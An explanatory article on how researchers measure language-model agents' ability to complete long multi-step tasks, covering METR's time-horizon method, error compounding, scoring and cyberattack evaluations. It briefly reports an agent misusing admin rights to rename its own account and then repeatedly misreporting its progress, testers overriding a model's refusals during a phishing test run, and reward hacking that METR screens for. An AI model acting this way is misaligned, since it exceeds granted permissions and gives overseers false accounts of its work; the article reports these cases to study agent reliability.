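# Measuring how well language models complete long, multi-step tasks on their own, including cyberattacks

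## What counts as a multi-step task done without human direction

A large language model is a computer program that continues text, for example by answering a question or finishing a half-written program. For several years researchers tested such models mostly on single questions. Other software now connects the models to command lines, web browsers and files, and they can take hundreds of actions in a row, each depending on earlier ones, without a person choosing the next step. Companies want to know how much work they can hand over to these models. Governments have a further reason to ask, because breaking into a company's network also takes a long series of steps.

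Skill at single steps was a poor guide to whether models could complete multi-step tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, a March 2025 post by METR, a research group in Berkeley, California, reports that models seemed to struggle more with stringing actions together than with individual actions.

### Agents, scaffolds and runs

*I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition* (Willison, 2025) defines an agent as something that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal. Simon Willison, a software developer, had earlier collected 211 definitions of the word from Twitter users. A tool is anything the model can operate by writing text, such as a command line. The goal determines when the loop stops. Business people often use "agent" to mean a substitute for a member of staff, which doesn't specify how the system works.

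A language model only produces text, so other software, called a scaffold (some authors prefer "harness"), has to carry out the actions it specifies. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) describes how this works. The scaffold sends the model a goal, such as setting up a Bitcoin wallet, and the kinds of action available. The model may write out some reasoning first, and then writes an action. The scaffold executes that action and adds both the action and its result to the text the model receives next, and the cycle repeats.

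A run is one attempt at a task, from start to finish. It ends when the agent declares the task finished, gets stuck in a repetitive loop, or uses up its allotted resources. Since the same agent can succeed on one run and fail on the next, testers usually make several runs per task.

Every score measures a model and its scaffold together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out. The scaffold can make a large difference. An engineering post from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes raising Claude's performance well above its baseline by changing only the prompts and scaffold design, before the gains levelled off.

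The allowance is usually a token budget, which caps how many tokens the agent may read and write in a run. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), counts input, output and reasoning tokens. Its caps ranged from 5 million tokens for an exam question to 100 million for an attack on a simulated network. The model rereads the growing record at each step, so a long run uses far more tokens than its visible output suggests.

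In a chat, a person does the planning and most of the error-checking, often without noticing, by reading each reply, discarding bad ones and deciding what to ask next. In an autonomous run, the agent has to do both. The degree of independence varies, however. The overseers in the study by Kinniment and colleagues generally gave no help with the tasks, but they did simulate the effects of risky actions, fix a faulty browsing tool and overwrite the model's refusals. One run, a phishing attack on a consenting student, needed ten such overrides, about 6% of the agent's actions. In some of the runs by McFadyen and colleagues, the software told the agent whether each answer was correct and let it try again. This feedback is a limited form of direction that is missing from most real jobs.

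### Steps that depend on one another

In an ordinary office task, an agent might have to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code is stored, copy the code from that location, and start a server with it. Each step is easy, but the agent cannot copy the code until it knows the location, and it cannot start the server until it has the copy.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that attempted such a task in a simulated software company. The agent had administrator rights in the company chat and used them to rename its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent its question to a different colleague and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was still waiting for a reply. The run ended after 22 minutes, with nothing copied and the account still under the wrong name. Two of the results returned to the agent showed evidence of the mistake,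 but it acted on neither. A person directing each step would probably have stopped it within a turn or two.

A long task also differs from many short ones in that its steps depend on each other. METR counts solving 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could each solve one. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives debugging a complex system as the typical long task, because each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already failed.

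Some mistakes also remove the means of recovery. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) gives the example of an agent that deletes its backups too early in a job. The deletion may cause no trouble for a long time, but any later error could be permanent.

### The product rule, and what repair does to it

Simple arithmetic shows why long tasks are so much harder to complete. Suppose that a task has *n* steps, that each succeeds with probability *p* regardless of earlier results, and that a single failure makes the whole task fail. The chance of finishing is then *p*^*n*. The table shows this chance for 32 steps, the number of milestones in The Last Ones, a simulated company network on which AISI tests cyberattacks.

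| Chance that one step succeeds | Chance that all 32 succeed, no repair | Chance that all 32 succeed if the agent repairs four errors in five | Number of steps at which the chance without repair drops below half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 72% | 94% | 69 |
| 98% | 52% | 88% | 35 |
| 95% | 19% | 72% | 14 |

The last column comes from solving the rule for length. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) show in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that success falls to a level *s* at a length of about ln(*s*)/ln(*p*). Halving the error rate per step, for example by improving from 98% to 99% accuracy, therefore roughly doubles the length of task that an agent can manage. The same improvement looks trivial on a test of single steps, and Sinha and colleagues argue that such tests can give a false impression of slowing progress. By the same formula, an agent that must succeed 80% of the time can manage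 only about a third of the length that it manages at 50%.

Real runs break the rule's assumptions. Errors can make further errors more likely. Wang and colleagues cite results for SWE-agent, an early coding agent, in which 90.5% of GPT-4's edits eventually succeeded, but only 57.2% did so after a failed edit. Harder files may explain part of that gap. Fixing errors, on the other hand, lowers the effective error rate. The third column of the table assumes that the agent notices and fixes four errors in five before they do any damage, which reduces a 5% error rate to 1%.

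Repair can help even when it isn't immediate. Wang and colleagues model a run as clean, contaminated or lost. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of picking up an error, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing for good. Without repair, about one run in ten survives 100 steps. If a contaminated run also has a 25% chance per step of returning to the clean state, about six in ten survive. They chose these numbers for illustration, but over a long run, the rate of repair can plausibly matter as much as the rate of error.

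Whether agents repair their mistakes seems to depend largely on whether anything alerts them. In *ASIWorld* (2026), a test set in a survival game, most agents eventually recovered from explicit errors, though often after much trial and error. They did worse when no error message prompted them, and tended to leave out small steps at the end of a long job. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs by teams of agents and found that the typical error occurred less than a fifth of the way through. In 72% of the runs, evidence against the error appeared before the failure; in 88% of those, no agent acted on it. A language model annotated the runs, and because the sample includes only failures, it can't show how often agents catch a mistake and go on to succeed. They evidently do so more often than they used to. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the paper behind METR's post,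 attributes the growth in what agents can complete mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use.

### Three meanings of "long"

A task's length can be counted in steps, but a step has no standard size. It may be one command or a milestone that takes dozens. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) defines a task's length as the number of decisions or actions it requires, whoever attempts it. An agent may take more than that number. Wang and colleagues note that repeated failures can stretch a task of twenty operations to eighty, so a very long record may be a sign that the agent struggled. A long task also does not require a model that can read a great deal of text at once, since a scaffold can summarise earlier steps as it goes.

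Human time is how long a skilled person takes to complete a task, either measured or estimated by an expert. For most of its tasks, METR pays professionals to attempt them with roughly the same instructions as the agents, and averages the times of those who succeed. These people are new to the material, so someone who already knew the project would often be faster. An agent's time horizon is the human time of tasks it completes with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%.

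METR (2026) describes an agent's time horizon as the amount of serial human labour the agent can replace at a 50% success rate, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the agent works alone for two hours. On the tasks they complete, agents are typically several times faster than people, partly because they often write code in one go and have less to look up. Running time can therefore understate how much work an agent has done. It can also overstate it. The agent that waited for Alex Turner took 98 actions over 22 minutes and changed two things in the outside world, both wrongly.

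How long a task takes a person gives some idea of how many tokens an agent will need. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour-long task and billions on a week-long one. The researchers have checked this only for software and hacking tasks, and individual tasks vary widely around the trend. Still, a fixed token budget cuts off the longest tasks first, so an agent that fails one of them may have lacked the ability or just run out of tokens.

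### Ways to score a run

A tester has to decide whether to give credit for unfinished work. All-or-nothing scoring gives credit only if the final result is right, while step counting gives credit for each completed step. The two methods can make the same agent look very different. An agent that completes each step with 95% reliability, independently of the others, finishes a 32-step chain 19% of the time. If each run stops at its first error, the agent completes about 15 of the 32 steps on average, a score of 48%. Step counting shows improvement earlier, but all-or-nothing scoring is closer to what a customer would pay for, because a partly finished job, such as a server that doesn't start, is not much use.

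A person or program must also judge the result. Programs can do this cheaply and consistently when the task has a checkable end state, such as when software passes its tests or the agent produces a string hidden in the system under attack. A good check is based on the result of the agent's actions, not on the agent's report of them. Anthropic notes that an agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. Automatic checks can also be too rigid. In one test, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected answer, but the program marked it as a failure.

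Human judges can recognise such cases. Kinniment and colleagues had people mark each run as complete, partially complete or not complete. On a task to list the ten most-read BBC news articles, any correct title counted as partial success. Human grading is slow and expensive, so many testers now ask another language model to grade the work against written criteria. This method needs checking against human opinion. The choice of judge affects the result. METR found that agents' performance dropped substantially when it assessed their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks, which suggests that passing those checks often overstates how usable the work is.

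Evaluators who run a task several times must also choose whether to require one success or success in every run. An agent that succeeds 75% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in three independent runs, but only a 42% chance of succeeding in all three. The first figure may be the relevant one for a hacker who can keep trying until one attempt works, while the second is much closer to what matters for a company that lets an agent deal with its customers.

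### From exam questions to agent tests

The standard test for early language models was MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on subjects from genetics to international law. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, when guessing would have earned 25%, and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023 (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). Later models clustered around 90%. Because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, these models had little room to improve, and the test no longer separated the best ones, a condition known as saturation.

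Several agent tests appeared in the second half of 2023, and the early scores were low. *WebArena* (2023) set 812 tasks on working mock websites and used programs to check the outcomes. An agent built on GPT-4 completed 14.41% of the tasks, compared with 78.24% for people. *AgentBench* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) tested 27 models in eight environments, including databases, a card game and an online shop, on problems that took roughly 5 to 50 turns. *SWE-bench* (2023) used 2,294 real problems from public software projects, and the best model, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of them. In December 2023, Kinniment and colleagues reported that their four agents could complete only the easiest of 12 tasks, which ranged from searching files for a password to the phishing attack.

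In 2024 OSWorld extended this kind of testing from web browsers to whole desktop computers, using scripts that inspect files, settings and databases after the run. On SWE-bench Verified, a vetted selection of the earlier SWE-bench problems, the best scores rose from 40% to over 80% in one year, according to Anthropic. But an 80% score on one test and a 14% score on another are not on a common scale. METR began measuring difficulty by how long tasks take humans, partly to provide one.

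### Two meanings of "uplift"

Researchers use "uplift" to mean either a new model's improvement over an earlier one on the same tasks, or the improvement in people's performance when they have access to a model. McFadyen and colleagues compared three successive models from Anthropic and three from OpenAI, keeping the scaffold, prompts and token budgets fixed so that only the model changed. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a randomised trial comparing people with and without access to a model, in which 157 participants attempted cybersecurity challenges between September 2025 and January 2026. AISI commissioned the trial to find out what access to AI adds for less skilled attackers.

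METR warns that doubling an agent's time horizon does not double the degree of automation. A person working with the agent still spends time writing instructions, waiting and checking the output. Even an agent that needs half as many interventions will probably fail in more complicated ways, and each failure will take a person longer to sort out.

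## Experiments that vary the number of steps or the test setup

The product rule assumes that every step is equally likely to fail, whatever happened before it. To test that assumption, researchers need tasks that differ only in their number of steps. Most benchmarks don't have such tasks, because their longer tasks also tend to be harder in other ways.

### Execution without planning

Sinha and colleagues gave language models a task that required no planning. Each model received a list that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, it then received one word and had to look up the word's number and add it to a running total. Because the sequence of words served as the plan and the list contained all the necessary knowledge, any failure was in execution.

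The models in the main experiment answered without writing out any reasoning. Nearly all of them got the first turn right almost every time, but by turn 15 even the best one, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. A model with a constant 99% accuracy per turn would have completed about 86% of its runs without an error up to that point. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns than smaller ones, although most of the smaller ones were nearly perfect on a single turn.

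Accuracy also fell over successive turns. The researchers scored each turn by whether the model correctly updated its own previous total, so an earlier error did not automatically make later turns wrong. Accuracy could have fallen because the record grew longer or because it contained errors. To separate these explanations, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was lower than at turn 1 even when the record had no errors, so length alone reduced it. Accuracy fell further as the share of planted errors rose. In models with over 200 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), the effect of length nearly disappeared, but the effect of past errors did not. Sinha and colleagues call the effect of past errors self-conditioning. They suggest that a model trained to produce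 the most likely continuation of a text will continue an error-filled record with more errors.

*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports a similar pattern without planted errors. Models made a mistake on 8.9% of steps right after a mistake, compared with 3.1% of steps right after a correct one. This difference could arise because errors cluster in difficult stretches of a task, an explanation that planting the errors rules out.

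Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, did not show the effect. The reasoning versions of Qwen3 were as accurate at turn 100 after a record full of wrong answers as after a perfect one. Their training may explain this, since it rewards correct results and not just likely continuations. The software also removed their earlier reasoning from the record, so they may have approached each turn afresh. Ordinary models also did better when they saw only the most recent turns, but this works only when a task doesn't depend on older information. Telling models to recheck the total at every turn was less successful, because they made new mistakes while checking and ran out of space sooner.

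The researchers also measured how many words a model could add up in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120. DeepSeek-V3, a very large model that answered without written reasoning, failed beyond six words. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures are better evidence of the value of reasoning than of current limits.

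### Which part of the work fails

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) split a 400-step task into components. A small model, Qwen3-8B, processed a ledger one record at a time without written reasoning. It had to number each record, add two figures, and flag any code that had appeared before. Over 20 runs it never misnumbered a record, but its risk of a first error in flagging repeats rose from about 0.2% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second. Part of that rise came from the design, because the most widely separated repeats could only occur late.

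Serval then inserted irrelevant text before each record. The model's numbering went wrong in all 20 runs, but the text had no clear effect on its additions. In another experiment, Serval raised the number in one of the model's earlier answers by 10, and the model kept counting from the wrong value in all 20 runs. When Serval put a reminder of the correct number before each later record, the model returned to the right count within two steps every time. A scaffold that stores such values outside the model could therefore prevent some failures in long runs, at least in small models.

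A wrong value also makes the results of later steps wrong, even when the model carries out those steps correctly. *Dude, Where's My State?* (2026) traced a 64-step sum in which 45 steps came out wrong. In 19 of them, the model lacked a value it needed. The other 26 were wrong only because of an earlier error.

Pai and Xian (2026) tested whether a reasoning model could carry exact values through a longer chain in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*. They had gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, compute MD5, a function that turns any text into a 32-character code. The calculation takes 196 dependent tool calls, and one wrong digit makes the result wrong. Of the 34 runs that produced a code, 21 (62%) produced the right one. That rate overstates how often the model succeeded because it excludes another 71 runs that never produced a code, although some of those were development runs that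 the researchers had aborted.

The runs failed unless the software returned the model's earlier reasoning to it at every turn. Moving that reasoning into the model's visible replies didn't help. The reasoning models that added up words didn't need their earlier reasoning, perhaps because each visible answer already contained the full total.

### Longer jobs built from the same parts

*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) varied the length of more realistic tasks, in which agents sent requests to simulated web services, for example to renew an expired login and then fetch a reading. Nineteen models attempted subtasks separately and in chains of up to 20. They completed 93% of the separate subtasks and 74% of the 20-subtask chains that at least one model completed, or 61% of all 20-subtask chains.

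Multiplying the success rates for the separate subtasks predicts a success rate of 41%, but the observed rate was 74%. Part of the difference comes from the grading, which checked only the final result and the earlier steps it depended on. Failures are also not independent, because a model that handles the early parts of a service tends to handle the later parts. The chains also involve less work than "20 subtasks" suggests, since a typical successful run took 14 tool calls. The result is a reason not to multiply benchmark scores together, but it doesn't show that errors are harmless in a chain where success depends on every step.

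### A half-life for agents

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the product rule to human time instead of steps. Suppose that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, counted in the minutes a person would need. Its success rate then declines like the quantity of a radioactive substance:

S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

Here *t* is the human time of the task and *h* is the agent's half-life, which equals its 50% time horizon. Each additional *h* of task time halves the success rate. As with steps, the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon (0.32*h*). An agent with a one-hour half-life would complete 19-minute tasks 80% of the time and 9-minute tasks 90% of the time, but would reach 99% only on tasks of about 52 seconds.

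Ord fitted such curves, which have one adjustable number, to METR's results on 170 tasks. They matched the data about as well as METR's logistic curves, which have two, though Ord did not compare the fits formally. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had estimated a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon is 0.25, within the margin of error of the predicted 0.32.

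People did not follow the formula. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so the formula would give a success rate of about 6% at 12 hours, but their actual rate was above 20%. People may be better at correcting their mistakes. The human data also combine people of different ability, which could also explain why their success rate fell more slowly.

Hamilton (2026) then fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data, S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)^κ). When κ is 1, this is Ord's formula, and when κ is below 1, the risk of failure per minute falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found κ below 1 for every model, mostly 0.6 to 0.9 for the best ones, and about 0.37 for people. In February 2026, Ord accepted in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that a constant risk of failure per minute was probably wrong. Hamilton's curve implies that Ord's formula underestimates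 success on tasks longer than the half-life and overestimates it on shorter ones. It also gives a 99% horizon a twentieth as long as METR's logistic curve does, though both curves fit the data about equally well.

However, a falling curve doesn't prove that the risk falls within any single task. If an agent has a half-life of 20 minutes on half of the tasks and five hours on the rest, its overall success rate is 50% at one hour and 39% at two hours. A one-hour half-life on every task would give 25% at two hours. The risk seems to fall only because the successes on longer tasks come almost entirely from the easier kind. Ord raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that if success rates at different task lengths follow a curve like Hamilton's with κ below 1, they can never rule out a risk that is constant, or even rising, within each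 task.

Repeated runs can provide more evidence about whether the risk of failure is constant within each task. If it is, two runs at a one-hour task should both succeed as often as one run at a two-hour task, however much the tasks differ in difficulty. Zhao's median estimates for the best models instead match two runs at one task with one run at a task only 1.3 to 1.4 times as long, which suggests that the risk rises during a task. It could also mean that tasks get harder for agents faster than human time suggests. The finding is fragile, since it disappeared in METR's newer data when Zhao kept only tasks with measured human times. The half-life formula is still a useful approximation near the 50% horizon, but neither it nor the alternatives can be trusted for 99% reliability.

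### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Repeated runs also show how consistent an agent is, which an average success rate doesn't show. For example, three agents that each attempt ten tasks five times could all have an expected success rate of 60%. Agent A has a 60% chance of success on every task. Agent B always completes six tasks and never completes the other four. Agent C always completes four, completes another four half the time, and never completes the last two.

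| Agent | Average success in one run | Tasks completed at least once in five runs | Tasks completed in all five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 99% | 8% |
| B | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| C | 60% | 79% | 41% |

Researchers usually write "pass@k" for success at least once in *k* runs and "pass^k" for success in all of them. If a task's runs are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, pass@k is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* and pass^k is *p*^*k*. Testers must calculate these for each task before averaging, because applying the formulas to the overall average assumes that the agent is equally likely to succeed at every task.

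τ-bench, a 2024 test of customer-service agents, introduced the stricter measure. According to *Beyond pass@1* (2026), GPT-4o completed 61% of its retail tasks on a single try but only 25% on all eight tries. If every task had been equally hard, the second figure would have been about 2%, so GPT-4o evidently resembled Agent C more than Agent A.

Wan and colleagues ran each of their 467 tasks five times per model. The models differed mostly in consistency. The weakest model completed 85% of tasks at least once and the best completed 92%, but the share completed all five times ranged from 42% to 86%.

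Requiring an agent to succeed in four runs out of four also shortens time horizons. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data in which this requirement cut the 50% horizon by a factor of 2.3 to 2.4.

### The same model in a different setup

Researchers can also keep the tasks fixed and change the test conditions, such as the limit on the number of steps a model can take. In *Odysseys* (2026), a test of web agents on long tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 perfectly completed under 45% of tasks with a limit of 100 steps and 76.5% with a limit of 200. Many of its failures at the lower limit were tasks it had not finished when it ran out of steps.

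METR measures most time horizons with two general scaffolds. In ReAct, the model takes one action at a time and sees the result. In Triframe, copies of the model propose several actions before each step, and other copies rate them. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a blog post, argues that METR's scaffolds are almost certainly worse than Claude Code and Codex, the coding tools that Anthropic and OpenAI have tuned for their own models. If so, METR's time horizons would be too short.

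METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found no statistically significant difference in time horizon between Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, or between GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe. To allow for chance, the researcher recalculated the horizons from many random resamples of the data. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Raising Claude Code's token budget from 8 million to 32 million barely changed its result.

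A moderate difference could still have gone unnoticed because the estimates are noisy. METR did not test GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 made for Codex, though the researcher doubted that it would more than double the horizon. Both coding tools are also designed for use with a person checking in. GPT-5 in Codex often ended its runs by offering further help, though no user was present. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how well these tools work with a person present.

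Technical faults can affect results far more than the choice between two working scaffolds. When Pai and Xian ran the same model through a second hosting company, only two of 73 runs finished, and both gave the wrong code.

### What a controlled experiment leaves out

Unless an experiment controls task length, it is hard to tell why models fail on long tasks. *InteractiveWorld* (2026) tested eight models on 120 tasks in six families. Success declined with task length in 45 of the 48 combinations of model and family, but the paper doesn't attribute the decline to length itself because the longer tasks may also have been harder in other ways.

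Adding up words removes that doubt, but it also removes most of what makes real work difficult. Each turn has only one right action, and the scoring gives no credit for fixing a mistake. To see whether self-conditioning matters elsewhere, Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that roughly 20% to 48% of them, depending on the benchmark, resembled self-conditioning. This evidence is weaker than the experiment because whether a step in such tasks is correct is partly a matter of opinion.

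An error rate per step measured on one kind of work doesn't hold for other kinds either. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* lengthened tasks in four domains by inserting necessary steps or joining tasks. Agents controlling a simulated robot could fail after only a few steps, while web agents handled a similar number.

Many of these experiments used small or older models, but recent models still struggle with longer tasks. *Openhagen Worlds* (2026) tests agents on simulated scientific research. A strong recent model solved most of the short projects but only 8 of the 14 projects with eight stages. A scripted solver completed 13 of those 14, so nearly all were feasible.

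## Timed task suites: the task-completion time horizon

METR's time horizon is an attempt to give a single figure for how much work an agent can do, which controlled experiments can't provide. It is based on a collection of software tasks that both people and agents have attempted.

### The tasks

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* used 170 tasks from three collections. The shortest come from SWAA (Software Atomic Actions), a set of 66 single-step tasks that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds. METR wrote them because it needed very easy tasks to measure models from before 2023 as well. HCAST supplied 97 tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, which take people from one minute to around 30 hours. The other seven come from RE-Bench, a set of open-ended research problems in machine learning that take an expert about eight hours each.

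| Human time | Example task |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Pick the shell script from a list of four file names |
| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | Find and fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | Write a script that converts data to another format, working out the rules from examples |
| 8 hours | Make a program for testing trading strategies about 30 times faster by writing code for graphics chips |

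Tasks that take about ten minutes are like the easiest meaningful steps of a real software project. They don't start to resemble small projects with some economic value of their own until they take about an hour.

Each HCAST task consists of written instructions, starting files and a program that scores the result. An agent can do every task by editing text through a command line. If the program scores a task on a sliding scale, METR sets a threshold for success. METR keeps most of the tasks private so that models aren't trained on the answers.

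METR also avoided selecting tasks on the basis that models failed them. Some well-known benchmarks contain only questions that the best models of the time got wrong, which makes models look weaker relative to people than they are. The HCAST designers aimed for realistic tasks instead, and METR finished writing the SWAA tasks before it saw any model attempt them.

### Timing people

The people METR hires are professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average. The 2025 paper used more than 800 of their attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. They succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts at the SWAA tasks, but in only 286 of 558 attempts at the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks. Someone had completed each task, but some of those successes came from METR's own staff or under other conditions, and METR left them out of the timings.

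METR calculates a task's human time as the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. It multiplies the times from all *n* successful attempts together and takes the *n*th root. If three people finish a task in 1, 2 and 8 hours, the geometric mean is about 2.5 hours, while the ordinary average is about 3.7. The geometric mean gives less weight to one very slow attempt. It also suits a method that works with the logarithm of time, because its logarithm is the ordinary average of the logarithms of the individual times.

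The calculation leaves out people's failed attempts, even if someone worked for a whole day before giving up. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, a blogger's reanalysis (ErnestScribbler, 2026), found that accounting for these failures would raise agents' horizons by 28% to 47%.

Some tasks have no usable timings, for example because too few people succeeded. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) examined the 228 tasks that METR used from January 2026. People typically made about four attempts at each task, but for 29% of the tasks METR had to use an expert's estimate of the time instead.

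### Running the agents

METR first tries a new model on a small set of development tasks to choose a scaffold and fix technical faults. It then starts six independent runs on each task in a separate, larger test set, for about 1,000 runs in total. Every run has a token limit and a time limit.

After the runs, METR checks whether the token budget was large enough and looks for reward hacking, in which an agent gets a passing score without doing the task as intended. Language models, keyword searches and people flag suspicious runs, and several human reviewers then decide whether to change the scores. The runs should take about a day, but the whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks, partly because the software breaks or the tasks need repair.

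### From success rates to a time horizon

METR fits the following curve to each agent's results:

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *a* − *b* log2(*t*)

Here *t* is a task's human time and *p* is the agent's chance of completing it. The odds of success are *p*/(1 − *p*), so an 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1. Each doubling of the human time lowers the logarithm of the odds by *b*. A larger *a* moves the curve towards longer tasks, and a larger *b* makes it steeper. Fitting the curve means finding the values of *a* and *b* that make the agent's actual successes and failures most likely.

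HCAST and SWAA contain families of similar tasks, such as making crosswords of different sizes. An agent that can make a small crossword can probably make a larger one too, so the results within a family are not independent evidence. To account for this, METR divides each task's weight by the square root of the number of tasks in its family. A family of nine tasks therefore counts three times as much as a task that is the only one in its family.

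The horizons follow directly from the formula. At 50%, the odds are 1 and their logarithm is 0, so:

log2(*t*50) = *a*/*b*

At 80%, the odds are 4, so:

log2(*t*80) = (*a* − ln 4)/*b*

Subtracting one equation from the other gives *t*80 = *t*50 × 2^(−ln 4/*b*). The ratio of the two horizons depends only on how steep the curve is.

Suppose that an agent has a 50% horizon of 16 hours, or 960 minutes, and that *b* is 0.6. The base-2 logarithm of 960 is about 9.91, so *a* is about 5.94. Subtracting ln 4 (about 1.39) from *a* and dividing by 0.6 gives about 7.6, so the 80% horizon is about 2^7.6 minutes, or 3.2 hours. This value of *b* is realistic because the 80% horizons in the 2025 paper are roughly a fifth as long as the 50% horizons, which corresponds to a *b* of about 0.6.

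| Human time of the task | Chance of success if the 50% horizon is 16 hours and *b* is 0.6 |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 97% |
| 1 hour | 92% |
| 3.2 hours | 80% |
| 16 hours | 50% |
| 32 hours | 35% |
| 64 hours | 23% |

Success rates fall gradually as tasks get longer. An agent with a 16-hour horizon fails about 1 in 12 one-hour tasks and completes nearly a quarter of tasks four times as long as its horizon.

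Results on very long tasks also affect the 80% horizon, because two numbers determine the whole curve. METR points out that an agent can have a shorter 80% horizon after getting better at the tasks it usually fails. Suppose the agent in the example improves on multi-day tasks, which raises its 50% horizon to 18 hours but flattens the curve to a *b* of 0.5. Its 80% horizon then falls from 3.2 hours to 2.6, though it has become no worse at any task. METR recommends a more flexible curve to anyone with enough tasks to fit one.

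METR gets a 95% confidence interval for each horizon by refitting the curve to random resamples of the task families, tasks and runs. Reproducing the full analysis takes roughly 300,000 fits.

METR calculates the doubling time separately, by plotting the logarithm of each horizon against the model's release date and fitting a straight line through the models that led the field when they came out. It does not use release dates to fit the individual curves, as Nguyen and Fithian note, so the method does not build in exponential growth.

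### Reading a horizon

A 16-hour horizon refers to a person's working time, not the agent's. The 50% success rate could mean that the agent completes half of all 16-hour tasks every time, or that it has an even chance at each one. In practice it is a mixture. METR looked at the results of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours. GPT-5 always completed about a third of them, never completed another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. Rerunning the agent until it succeeds would therefore help with only some of its failures.

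The task lengths also reflect how long the work takes someone new to it. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, METR had contractors fix some real issues in its own software, and they took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. If that ratio held more widely, a task that takes a contractor 16 hours would take a maintainer about one to three. An employer comparing an agent with experienced staff should therefore expect a much shorter horizon than METR's figure.

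The figure also does not apply to other occupations. METR found similar exponential trends in several other fields, but with different horizons, and expects horizons across all economically valuable work to span several orders of magnitude.

### The 2025 results

The first study covered 13 leading models released between 2019 and early 2025. The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of around 50 minutes. The longest 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months over that period. An exponential curve fitted this growth much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which grows without limit as it approaches a fixed date. The 80% horizons grew at a similar rate.

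The researchers checked whether the growth depended on their choice of tasks. When they left out the very short SWAA tasks, the growth rate for 2023 to 2025 was within 11% of the rate for the whole period. They also rated the longer tasks on 16 features that make real work messy, such as limited resources or an environment that changes during the task. Agents did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but they improved at a similar pace on both.

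The horizon doubled even faster on SWE-bench Verified, which has its own estimates of how long each problem takes. The paper suggests a possible reason. The estimates are meant to reflect how long people who already know the software would take, and they may understate the time an outsider would need, especially on the easier problems. That would make weaker models' horizons look too short and the later growth look too fast.

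If the horizon kept doubling every seven months, it would reach one working month (167 hours) between late 2028 and early 2031. Even a large error in the measured horizons would not change this forecast much. If all of them were ten times too long, agents would need another 3.3 doublings, or about two more years, to reach the same point.

### Time Horizon 1.1

Most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, and by late 2025 the best models were completing many of them. In January 2026, METR released Time Horizon 1.1, with 228 tasks. METR added 73 tasks, all from HCAST, removed 15, and revised another 53, many of which had confusing instructions, faulty scoring or loopholes that agents could exploit. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had measured human times for only five of the 31.

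METR also switched from Vivaria, its own software for running tests, to Inspect, which AISI had developed. It retested some models on both systems to see whether the switch affected the results. GPT-4o and o3 did slightly better under Vivaria on the old tasks. On the new suite, the difference was very small, with o3's horizon at 116 minutes under Vivaria and 119 under Inspect.

METR estimated new horizons for 14 models. The table shows some of them in minutes.

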